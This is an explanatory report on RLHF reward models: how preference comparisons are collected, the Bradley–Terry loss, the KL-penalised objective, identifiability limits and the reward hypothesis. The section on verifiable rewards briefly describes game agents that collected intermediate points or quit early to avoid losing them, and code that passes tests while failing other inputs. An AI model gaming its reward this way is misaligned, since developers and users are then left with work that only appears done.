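# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how they are built, what they assume, and how they shape training

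## What a reward model is and where it sits in training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate response and returns one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models that have already learned to predict text. People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In that last stage, the score replaces human judgement of individual responses, so errors in the score can become patterns in the language model's responses.

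### What next-token prediction leaves out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Pre-training adjusts the model to maximise the sum of log π(next token | preceding text) over a huge body of text, where π is the model's probability. This raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next, but the sum has no term for a user or a task.

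OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes part of the untruthful and toxic output of GPT-3, the company's large language model at the time, to this objective. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 wrote more requests, to explain the theory of gravity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This output is useless as an answer, but it is presumably a fair prediction of web text, since a page with one such exercise often has several.

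Training on better text solves only part of the problem. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that likelihood training does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Likelihood training also pushes the model to put probability on every human example, including the poor ones.

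It is hard to write a formula for quality that a model can be trained on. For summaries, researchers had ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a summary and a human-written reference, but it tracks human judgement poorly. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries optimised for a learned reward to summaries optimised for ROUGE. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives humour as a goal for which nobody has a usable formula. For the moon-landing prompt, a program could count sentences and flag rare words, but it could not tell whether a child would follow the explanation, the way an adult reading two answers side by side usually can.

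### The pipeline, with one prompt

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version of the method that became standard. They used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. A labeller receives the moon-landing prompt and writes a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer's tokens given the prompt. The loss is the same as in pre-training, applied to chosen examples. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The resulting model answers the question instead of continuing the list. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, and continue training another copy, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that selects actions. Here it is the language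 model, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

Demonstrations are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that there is rarely a single correct response to imitate for tone, safety or creativity. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, so the next step is to collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the moon-landing prompt. One might describe the stages of the Saturn V rocket, while another might say that people flew to the Moon, walked about in big white suits and brought home some rocks. A labeller then ranks the answers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four yields six preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one.

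The label carries very little information. Liu and colleagues show a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer, perhaps because of the name, the caution, or the fuller style. The pair alone does not show which, so the features that matter must be learned by fitting a network to many such pairs.

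Developers then fit the reward model. They take a language model, replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number, and train it to score the preferred response in each pair above the other. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one response over the other. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train their reward model.

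In the last stage, developers train the policy on unlabelled prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The policy writes an answer about the moon landing, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can then collect comparisons on the new policy's answers and repeat the process. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO, so its reward model had to score text from a policy that had moved away from the main source of the reward model's training data.

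Learning from comparisons predates its use on language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it to deep networks, with the aim of training behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate. Judging every action by hand would have cost far too much, so non-experts compared clips of one or two seconds from Atari games and simulated robots. The comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written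 references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size, though greater length explained some of the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions in 2022. Their labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and at equal size they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time.

### The objective

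Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score and π₀ for the reference model. The policy is trained to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) ) ]

where prompts x come from a fixed collection and responses y come from the policy itself. The first term is the expected learned reward. The other is a charge for departing from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is the sum over all responses of

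π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

This is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The weight β > 0 sets the price.

Suppose the moon-landing prompt had only three possible responses, with learned rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.7. A new policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected reward of 1.3. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.2 · log(0.4) + 0.3 · log(1) + 0.5 · log(2.5), or about 0.27 with natural logarithms. With β = 0.5, the KL penalty is about 0.14, so the new policy scores 1.16 and the reference model scores 0.7. With β = 5, the penalty is about 1.37, which is more than the new policy's entire expected reward, so the reference model scores higher. The two scores are equal at β ≈ 2.2.

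Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep trying varied responses instead of collapsing onto one, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The second reason applies only because r is an estimate of what people want. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term to InstructGPT's training objective that rewards predicting pre-training text, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some public language benchmarks.

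### One choice or a sequence of choices

When reinforcement learning is applied to text generation, an action can be defined as either a complete response or a single token. If it is a complete response, the task is a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation, makes one choice, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated situation. If it is a single token, the task is a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state in which the next one is taken.

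| Element | Whole response (bandit) | Token by token (Markov decision process) |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and all tokens written so far |
| Action | A complete response | The next token |
| Policy | Distribution over responses | Distribution over the vocabulary |
| Transition | None: the episode ends | The new token joins the text, with no randomness |
| Learned reward | One score for the response | Usually zero until the final token, then the score |

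The quantity to maximise is the same under both descriptions, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and so the logarithm in the KL penalty splits exactly into a sum over tokens. InstructGPT's training mixed the two descriptions, since Ouyang and colleagues call their environment a bandit but apply the KL penalty at every token.

The difficulty appears in a different place in each view. In the bandit view, it is the number of actions. Chaudhari and colleagues cite a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for the LLaMA models, which allows roughly 10²²⁵ sequences of 50 tokens, and any set of comparisons covers only a tiny fraction of them. In the token view, each choice is manageable, but the score arrives only at the end. If an answer about the moon landing goes wrong in its fourth sentence, the single score does not show which tokens caused the error.

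### Three quantities called reward

Papers on RLHF use "reward" for three quantities that can differ. The ground-truth reward, written r⋆(x, y) here, is the unobserved function assumed to underlie people's judgements. Chaudhari and colleagues call it the oracular reward. The learned reward r(x, y) is the reward model's output, and it is the only one of the three that the training algorithm uses. Developers use the third, the evaluation score, to decide whether training worked. It is often the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model's responses to a baseline's.

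A higher average r after training is only weak evidence by itself that r⋆ also rose, because training optimizes r directly. Human evaluation gives better evidence, but evaluators can apply a different standard from the one used for the training labels. InstructGPT's labellers prioritized helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so a policy could follow the training labels perfectly and still score poorly on some outputs.

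### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a learned reward. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a script can check the model's final answer against it. A script can also run code the model writes against tests. Developers call these verifiable rewards and now use them alongside learned ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training recipes that combine verifiable rewards with human preferences, including those for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, and DeepSeek R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning.

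A check of this kind applies one fixed rule to all text, whereas a reward model has to extrapolate from its comparisons and may do so badly on unusual text. The check is still only as good as its specification, because code can pass every test and fail on an input that the tests omit. Kaufmann and colleagues describe older cases with hand-written rewards, in which game-playing agents collected intermediate points without reaching the goal or quit early to avoid losing points. Most requests can't be checked this way. For example, no script can decide which account of the moon landing suits a six-year-old, and for requests like that the learned reward remains the usual substitute for asking a person.

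### What has to be true for this to work

According to Chaudhari and colleagues, RLHF assumes that a user's goal can be expressed as a reward function and that a machine learning model can approximate that function. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, start with the more basic premises that human preferences exist and can be quantified, and add that a higher score has to mean better behaviour. The pipeline above has four requirements.

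1. A scalar exists. For every prompt and response there is one number r⋆(x, y), and people's judgements follow from it.
2. Choices reveal it. A known rule connects the difference in r⋆ between two responses to the chance that a labeller prefers one of them.
3. A network can learn it from a limited set of comparisons, well enough to score prompts and responses that nobody labelled.
4. Maximising the estimate helps. When training raises the average of r, the average of r⋆ rises as well.

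A reward model can fail because its network generalises badly or, separately, because people's judgements do not follow from a single number. Collecting more comparisons may fix the first problem, but not the second.

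## How comparisons are turned into a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, which nearly all developers use to connect scores with labels, began as a method for ranking competitors from the results of their games. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formulated it again in 1952, according to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026). In a game, the players' abilities are fixed and the result is random. It is less obvious what is random when a person reads two texts and picks one, and the early RLHF papers did not specify it.

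### From biased judgements to a probability

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the model from three premises.

1. Every response y to a prompt x has a fixed utility r⋆(x, y).
2. An annotator perceives r⋆(x, y) + b, where b is that person's bias about that response, and always picks the response with the larger total. The randomness comes from which annotator happens to do the labelling.
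3. The difference between the biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, so the probability that it falls below t is σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

An annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ when r⋆(x, y₁) + b₁ > r⋆(x, y₂) + b₂, which is the same as b₂ − b₁ < r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂). The logistic premise gives the probability of that event directly:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂) )

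where ≻ stands for "beats".

The logistic premise looks inconsistent once there are three responses. The difference b₁ − b₃ is the sum of b₁ − b₂ and b₂ − b₃, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues point out that the two differences share b₂ and so are not independent. All three differences can be logistic if each response has its own independent bias from a Gumbel distribution, with the same scale for every response. A Gumbel variable with location m and scale 1 falls below u with probability exp(−e^(−(u−m))). Let m₁ and m₂ be the two utilities. The probability that the first total exceeds the second is then

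∫ e^(−(u−m₁)) · exp( −e^(−u) (e^(m₁) + e^(m₂)) ) du = e^(m₁) / (e^(m₁) + e^(m₂))

and dividing top and bottom by e^(m₁) turns the fraction into σ(m₁ − m₂). The fraction itself is Luce's choice rule from psychology, in which people choose an option with probability proportional to its strength, here e^(m).

If the noise is Gaussian, so that the bias difference is a standard normal variable, the probability that y₁ is preferred becomes Φ(r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. This is Thurstone's 1927 model. When the two noise distributions are scaled to equal variance, the logistic and Gaussian models nearly agree on close pairs. For a utility gap of 1.5, the logistic model gives 0.82 and the Gaussian model 0.80. They differ more when the gap is large. At a gap of 6, the worse response should win about once in 400 comparisons under logistic noise and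 about once in 2,100 under Gaussian noise, so a careless click on the worse response is much less likely under Thurstone's model. Sun and colleagues attribute the popularity of the logistic form to better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

The premises imply the Bradley–Terry formula, but other assumptions can lead to it. A single annotator whose judgement wavers from one reading to the next can also produce it, so when 82% of labels favour one response, we cannot tell from that share whether people wavered or firmly disagreed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a distribution of scores and recovers Bradley–Terry as a special case.

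### The loss and its gradient

Developers replace r⋆ with a network r_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, and look for the θ that makes the collected labels most probable. Take one pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, and let Δ = r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻). The loss for the pair is

L(θ) = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

and training minimises its average over all pairs. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product, which the logarithm turns into a sum. Lambert warns that maximising the average probability, without the logarithm, is a different objective. (The loss printed in the paper by Sun and colleagues lacks the logarithm, although they call it cross-entropy.)

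Differentiating gives

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · ( ∇r_θ(x, y⁺) − ∇r_θ(x, y⁻) ).

A gradient step moves θ against ∇L, which pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) scales the step and equals the probability that the network currently assigns to the opposite label.

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the moon-landing answer about big white suits and 0.5 to the one about rocket stages, and the labeller preferred the first. Then Δ = 1.5, the predicted preference probability is about 0.82, the loss is about 0.20 and the gradient weight is about 0.18. If the labeller had preferred the second answer, the weight would have been 0.82. The weight shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows, to 0.05 at a lead of 3 and 0.007 at a lead of 5. The network therefore learns mostly from pairs that it ranks wrongly or scores about equally.

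The weight never reaches zero, though, so if a pair has only one label, or all its labels agree, training pushes the gap up without limit. This also causes overfitting in methods that train a policy on preferences directly. When labels disagree, the loss has a minimum at a finite gap. If ten people compare the two answers and eight choose the white suits, the ten gradients cancel where σ(Δ) = 0.8, at a gap of log 4 ≈ 1.39.

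Han and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that, for a fixed list of competitors, finite best-fitting scores exist if and only if a chain of wins leads from every competitor to every other. The scores are then unique once their average is fixed. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models, easily meets this condition. Sun and colleagues report that it has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. Reward-model data, by contrast, typically have N/2 comparisons for N responses. Each response appears only once, so fitting a separate score to each would push every score toward plus or minus infinity.

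Comparisons can be turned into a reward because the same function scores every response. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the text. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Because all responses share these weights, a label on answers about the moon landing also affects how answers about South Africa are scored.

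### Likelihood and prior

Chaudhari and colleagues describe reward fitting as maximum a posteriori estimation, which means choosing the parameters that are most probable given the data. By Bayes' rule the posterior probability of θ is proportional to the likelihood of the labels times the prior probability of θ, so the estimate is

θ̂ = argmax [ Σ log σ(Δᵢ) + log p(θ) ]

with the sum running over preference pairs. The sum is the log-likelihood, and the Bradley–Terry model enters only there. The term log p(θ) is the prior, which favours some parameter settings before any labels come in. Developers seldom write it down. It enters through regularisation, some of it explicit, such as a penalty on large weights (equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero), and some implicit, such as stopping after a single pass over the data, which Lambert gives as the most common practice.

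When labels are sparse, the prior has a large influence on the estimated rewards. Suppose we have one pair of responses with one label, and we put a Gaussian prior with mean zero directly on the gap between the two rewards. With a prior variance of 1, the best estimate of the gap is 0.40, which gives a preference probability of 0.60. With a variance of 10, the estimate is 1.63 and the probability is 0.84. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on the prior, although the label determines its sign.

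### Ratings, rankings, ties and grades

Other kinds of feedback need other likelihoods. With ratings, annotators give each response a number and developers minimise the sum of (r_θ(x, y) − rating)². This is maximum likelihood if each rating equals r⋆ plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. Using ratings also requires annotators to share a scale, so that one person's 4 means the same as another's. Chaudhari and colleagues expect absolute scores to take more effort than comparisons and to be less consistent, because in a comparison each response serves as a baseline for the other. However, ratings record how good each response is, while comparisons record only which is better, so two bad answers can produce the same preference label as two good ones.

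Counting pairs overstates how much information a ranking provides. Ranking nine responses gives 9 · 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, whereas rating them gives nine data points. But many of the pairs follow from the others: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of them provides about as much information as 18 yes-or-no answers.

The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of the whole ranking by applying Luce's rule to each choice the annotator makes, first picking the best of K responses, then the best of the rest, and so on.

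P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ e^(r_k) / ( e^(r_k) + … + e^(r_K) ), for k from 1 to K − 1

The Plackett–Luce model for rankings of K responses reduces to Bradley–Terry when K = 2, and for any K it describes annotators who add independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sort the totals. It assumes that the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is in the list, which is doubtful when the list holds near-duplicates. For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking in that order has probability 0.49. Treating its three pairs as independent gives 0.47 and assigns another 0.13 to circular results, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no ranking can contain. An annotator who ranks the whole list reads each response once instead of once for every pair it appears in, but has to keep all K in mind.

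A comparison model that allows ties needs a third outcome. *EmoPrefer* (2025) ranks models by strength and gives a tie between models of strengths θ₁ and θ₂ the probability ν / (θ₁ + θ₂ + ν), where the constant ν sets how common ties are. This form suits a single ranking, but in a reward model it oddly makes the chance of a tie depend on the level of the two rewards as well as the gap between them. With θ = e^r and ν = 1, rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 tie 10% of the time, while rewards of 0 and −1.5, which have the same gap, tie 45% of the time. Davidson's older model avoids this by replacing ν with ν√(θ₁θ₂), which gives 28% for both pairs.

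In either model, a tie means the two sides are close, but an annotator may choose a tie for other reasons. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) raises this problem with its own data, where the null outcome is the most common and can mean that nothing stood out. Preference datasets often have the same problem because they use one label for both "about equal" and "not sure".

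Many datasets also record how much better the preferred response was. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews three ways developers have adapted the Bradley–Terry loss to these grades. The Llama 2 team at Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap, the HelpSteer2 dataset's developers multiplied the loss by m, and Gunter and colleagues replaced the label with a target probability p. The gradient weights below are for the moon-landing pair, which has a gap of 1.5. Training widens the gap when the weight is positive and narrows it when the weight is negative.

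| Loss | "Significantly better" | Weakest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Margin: −log σ(Δ − m), with m from 3 down to 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Scaled: −m · log σ(Δ), with m from 3 down to 1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Soft label: target p from 0.95 down to 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.17 |

The same strong grade pushes the two rewards apart six times as hard under the margin loss as under soft labels. Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of the three losses comes from a model of how people assign grades, so there is no principled way to choose m or p. They use an ordered logit model instead, which adds logistic noise to the reward gap and assigns the grade according to which thresholds the sum falls between. Training learns the thresholds along with the reward. With three outcomes and thresholds at −1 and 1, a gap of 1.5 gives "better" a probability of 0.62, "about equal" 0.30 and "worse" 0.08. Their models predicted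 held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time and matched or beat the older losses on benchmarks. Grading takes the annotator little extra effort beyond the comparison, but the model assumes that all annotators draw the line between "slightly better" and "better" in the same place. Also, if every training example already falls between the right thresholds, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss, so they have to add regularisation.

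### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons don't fully determine the reward. A label depends on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to r(x, y) fits the comparisons equally well. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 for the two moon-landing answers fit as well as 2.0 and 0.5. Liu and colleagues advise either fixing the level by convention or reading the scores only relative to one another.

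The choice of c(x) does not affect policy training, because c(x) adds the same amount, E[c(x)], to the objective J(π) for every policy. Other uses of the reward can depend on it. For example, if a developer keeps only the training examples that score above 5, the selection depends on c(x), which the labels do not constrain.

Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward undetermined. If the annotators' biases have scale s, the preference probability is σ( (r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂)) / s ). Utilities of 4.0 and 1.0 with s = 2 give the same preference probability as 2.0 and 0.5 with s = 1, so fitting can recover only r⋆/s. This does little harm if s is the same for all comparisons, since doubling both the reward and the KL weight β doesn't change the best policy. But s probably varies by subject. If it is 0.5 for arithmetic and 2 for tone, the policy receives 2 points of learned reward for one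 unit of real utility in arithmetic, but only 0.5 for the same improvement in tone.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether such ambiguity matters. They represent a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would generate in unlimited supply. An application is a function g that maps each reward function to what the developer wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. If r⋆ is the true reward function, a sound learning algorithm may return any r with f(r) = f(r⋆). The data are sufficient for the application if every such r also satisfies g(r) = g(r⋆).

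In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, perfect comparisons leave the reward strictly more ambiguous than noisy ones do. Under Bradley–Terry, the exact choice probabilities determine every reward difference within a prompt, in units of the noise. If annotators made no errors, their labels would determine only the order of the responses, and any increasing transformation of the rewards would fit equally well.

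Their framework also covers rewards given at each step. One transformation they use is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state (here, each partial text) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step, where γ discounts later rewards. If Φ is zero at the end of a response, the additions cancel over the whole response except for −Φ(x). This term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so comparing those responses cannot reveal it. Labels on whole responses therefore cannot determine how much credit belongs to each token.

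### Whether the right order is enough

If the goal is only to find good responses, the size of the gaps between rewards may not matter. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks one prompt–response pair above another whenever r⋆ does. Any strictly increasing transformation of r⋆ meets this requirement. They also loosen the noise model by assuming that annotators pick the better response with probability ξ(|Δr⋆|), where ξ can be any increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone are both special cases.

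One theorem shows that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels also agrees with the true order, but its conditions are strict. When its two tolerances, ε and δ, are both 0.05, the model must match 99.75% of the labels, and annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on all but a fraction κ of pairs. The model is then guaranteed to order at least a fraction 0.75 − κ of pairs correctly. No model can match 99.75% of labels if a quarter of them are wrong, so the theorem doesn't show whether a model trained on ordinary preference data orders pairs correctly.

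This idea justifies a simpler training method. Developers can break up the pairs, label each response 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, train a standard classifier on single responses, and use its logit (the log-odds of a win) as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response beats a random opponent. For responses to the same prompt, this win rate rises with utility r⋆, so the logit preserves their order, but it may not preserve the order of responses to different prompts. For example, a response of utility 2 whose opponents also have utility 2 wins half the time and gets a logit of 0, while a response of utility 0.5 whose opponents have utility −1 gets a logit of 1.5.

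Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) tested the classifier in more than 12,000 runs in their peer-reviewed paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. They used six language models and Anthropic's two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. They simulated annotators by taking "true" scores from an openly available reward model and adding noise to its choices. They trained small networks on fixed text embeddings with the Bradley–Terry loss and compared them with classifiers built from the same kind of network or from decision trees. To measure success, they sampled 500 responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest learned reward, and looked up its "true" score.

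The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, including at every training-set size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when that share was below 10%.

This is good evidence for using classifiers in best-of-n selection, where only the order of the rewards matters. It has little bearing on reinforcement learning, which the experiments left out because of its cost. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between rewards also matter. For example, if three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a policy that always gives the middle one averages 1, while a policy that gives the best one 40% of the time and the worst one otherwise averages 0.8. If the top reward is 8 instead of 2, the order is the same, but the second policy now averages 3.2. Without a KL penalty,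 the optimal policy gives the best response every time in both cases. With the penalty, the optimal policy is a mixture of responses, and their proportions depend on the gaps.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

The Bradley–Terry formula does not require the two responses to answer the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues argue that using different prompts may be better because of how it affects label accuracy. Suppose an annotator of skill a chooses correctly with probability σ(a|Δr⋆|), where a is the inverse of the noise scale s. (Sun and colleagues write β for skill, but this report uses β for the KL weight.) They calculate that if the utilities of a model's responses to one prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v, and a²v = 1, about 67.5% of labels are correct.

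The 67.5% figure appears to be the result of a factor-of-two error in the variance. The difference between two independent draws has variance 2v, and the printed density for label accuracy uses 2v, but integrating it at a²v = 1 gives about 72.5%. The integral gives 67.5% at a²v = 0.5. The argument still holds with the corrected figure. Responses to different prompts also differ because some prompts get better answers on average, so their utilities tend to be further apart and annotators should make fewer errors. If the prompt averages also follow a Gaussian with variance v, accuracy at a²v = 1 rises from 72.5% to about 78%. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt pairs are labelled at least as accurately on average for any symmetric, single-peaked utility distribution of a common shape, provided that ξ is increasing and concave.

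In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt pairs beat those trained on the same number of same-prompt pairs. The advantage depended on the gap in true score between the two responses in a same-prompt pair. When they used the two middle-ranked of ten responses to each prompt, same-prompt training often produced a useless reward model, and cross-prompt training helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst of the ten, most of the advantage disappeared. Randomly drawn pairs had gaps about as small as the middle-ranked ones.

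Results from simulated annotators may not carry over to people. A simulated annotator can score any text, so it can compare responses to different prompts, such as a moon-landing story for a six-year-old and an answer about the president of South Africa. But a person may have no stable view of which response better answers its own prompt, and in that case the assumption of a single utility scale across prompts fails.

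The other reason is that a more accurate label is not necessarily more informative. Under Bradley–Terry, the information one label carries about the reward gap between two responses is p(1 − p), where p is the preference probability. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.15 at a gap of 1.5. Sun and colleagues' error bound for neural reward models has p(1 − p) in the denominator for the same reason, and they conclude from it that comparisons should be between responses relatively close in reward. Part of the information in a cross-prompt label is also about the difference in reward level between the two prompts, which policy training does not use.

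## What a single number per response can and cannot represent

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response to a prompt has one fixed utility, r⋆(x, y). This assumption has four parts. Any two responses must be comparable, meaning that a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Preferences must be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person must judge the same pair the same way each time, apart from random errors that depend only on the gap in utility. When labels come from many people, one function must represent everyone's preferences.

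Annotators cannot report that two responses are incomparable if the labelling form makes them choose. Someone who finds one answer kinder and the other more accurate, and cannot weigh kindness against accuracy, still has to pick one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward can only encode goals without incomparable values. One label per pair also does not distinguish incomparability from indifference. An annotator who found two answers exactly equal would choose one if it were slightly improved, whereas an annotator who could not compare them would stay undecided.

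### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is the general claim in reinforcement learning that one number is enough to represent any goal. In Richard Sutton's 2004 formulation, every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which goals can be expressed by a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. The paper proves that no Markov reward can express some goals in some environments, and that this holds for each of three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

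A spelling rule shows why. Suppose a writer chooses British or American spelling at two points in a text, and either will do as long as the choices match. Let the reward depend only on the position and the current choice. The totals V for the four possible texts then satisfy

V(British, British) + V(American, American) = V(British, American) + V(American, British)

because each side adds up the same four rewards. If both consistent texts reach the maximum V\*, the two mixed texts also sum to 2V\*. Neither can exceed V\*, so both must equal it, and the reward cannot favour consistency. Abel and colleagues use an example with the same structure, in which an agent has to act differently in two states.

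Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for a reward to exist. They treat a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, where a history is everything that has happened so far. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already shown that such preferences match a ranking by expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

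- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ that depends only on that step. Goals like the spelling rule violate this axiom. But if the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough, because each step's reward can be the utility that step adds.

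A reward model avoids this problem because it scores the response as a whole. It can give 1 to texts with consistent spelling and 0 to the rest. The remaining limits concern how a policy's responses relate to each other. For example, a rule might require the policy to take the same side on two different prompts, whichever side that is. The spelling argument applies again here, because the reward model scores each response separately.

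A single score per response also cannot express a preference for random behaviour. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Likewise, if a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10 and all ten answers score the same, always answering 7 earns as much reward as choosing uniformly. The KL penalty breaks the tie, but in favour of the reference model's distribution over the answers, which need not be uniform.

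Limits on how often something may happen violate the independence axiom. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that gives risky advice in at most 5% of responses. Policy A never gives risky advice and has an average helpfulness of 1. Policy B gives it 8% of the time and averages 2. The developer prefers A to B, but prefers a half-and-half mixture of them to A, since the mixture gives risky advice only 4% of the time and averages 1.5. No expected score can produce that order, because if A scores higher than B, A also scores higher than the mixture. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such constrained goals do not always fit their account of what a goal is.

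They also reply to the objection that people are irrational, arguing that their axioms apply to goals and that people can pursue a rational goal badly. This reply is weaker in RLHF, where the labels are behaviour and nobody observes the goal behind them.

### Majorities that go in a circle

A group can have intransitive preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three answers about the moon landing. Answer A describes the rocket's stages, B the white suits, and C what the astronauts ate.

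| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that, of three annotators, two prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majority preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. If developers fit Bradley–Terry scores to these votes, symmetry makes the three scores equal, so the model predicts an even split on each pair when the real split is 67 to 33. Equal scores create no training pressure to change how often a policy produces each answer.

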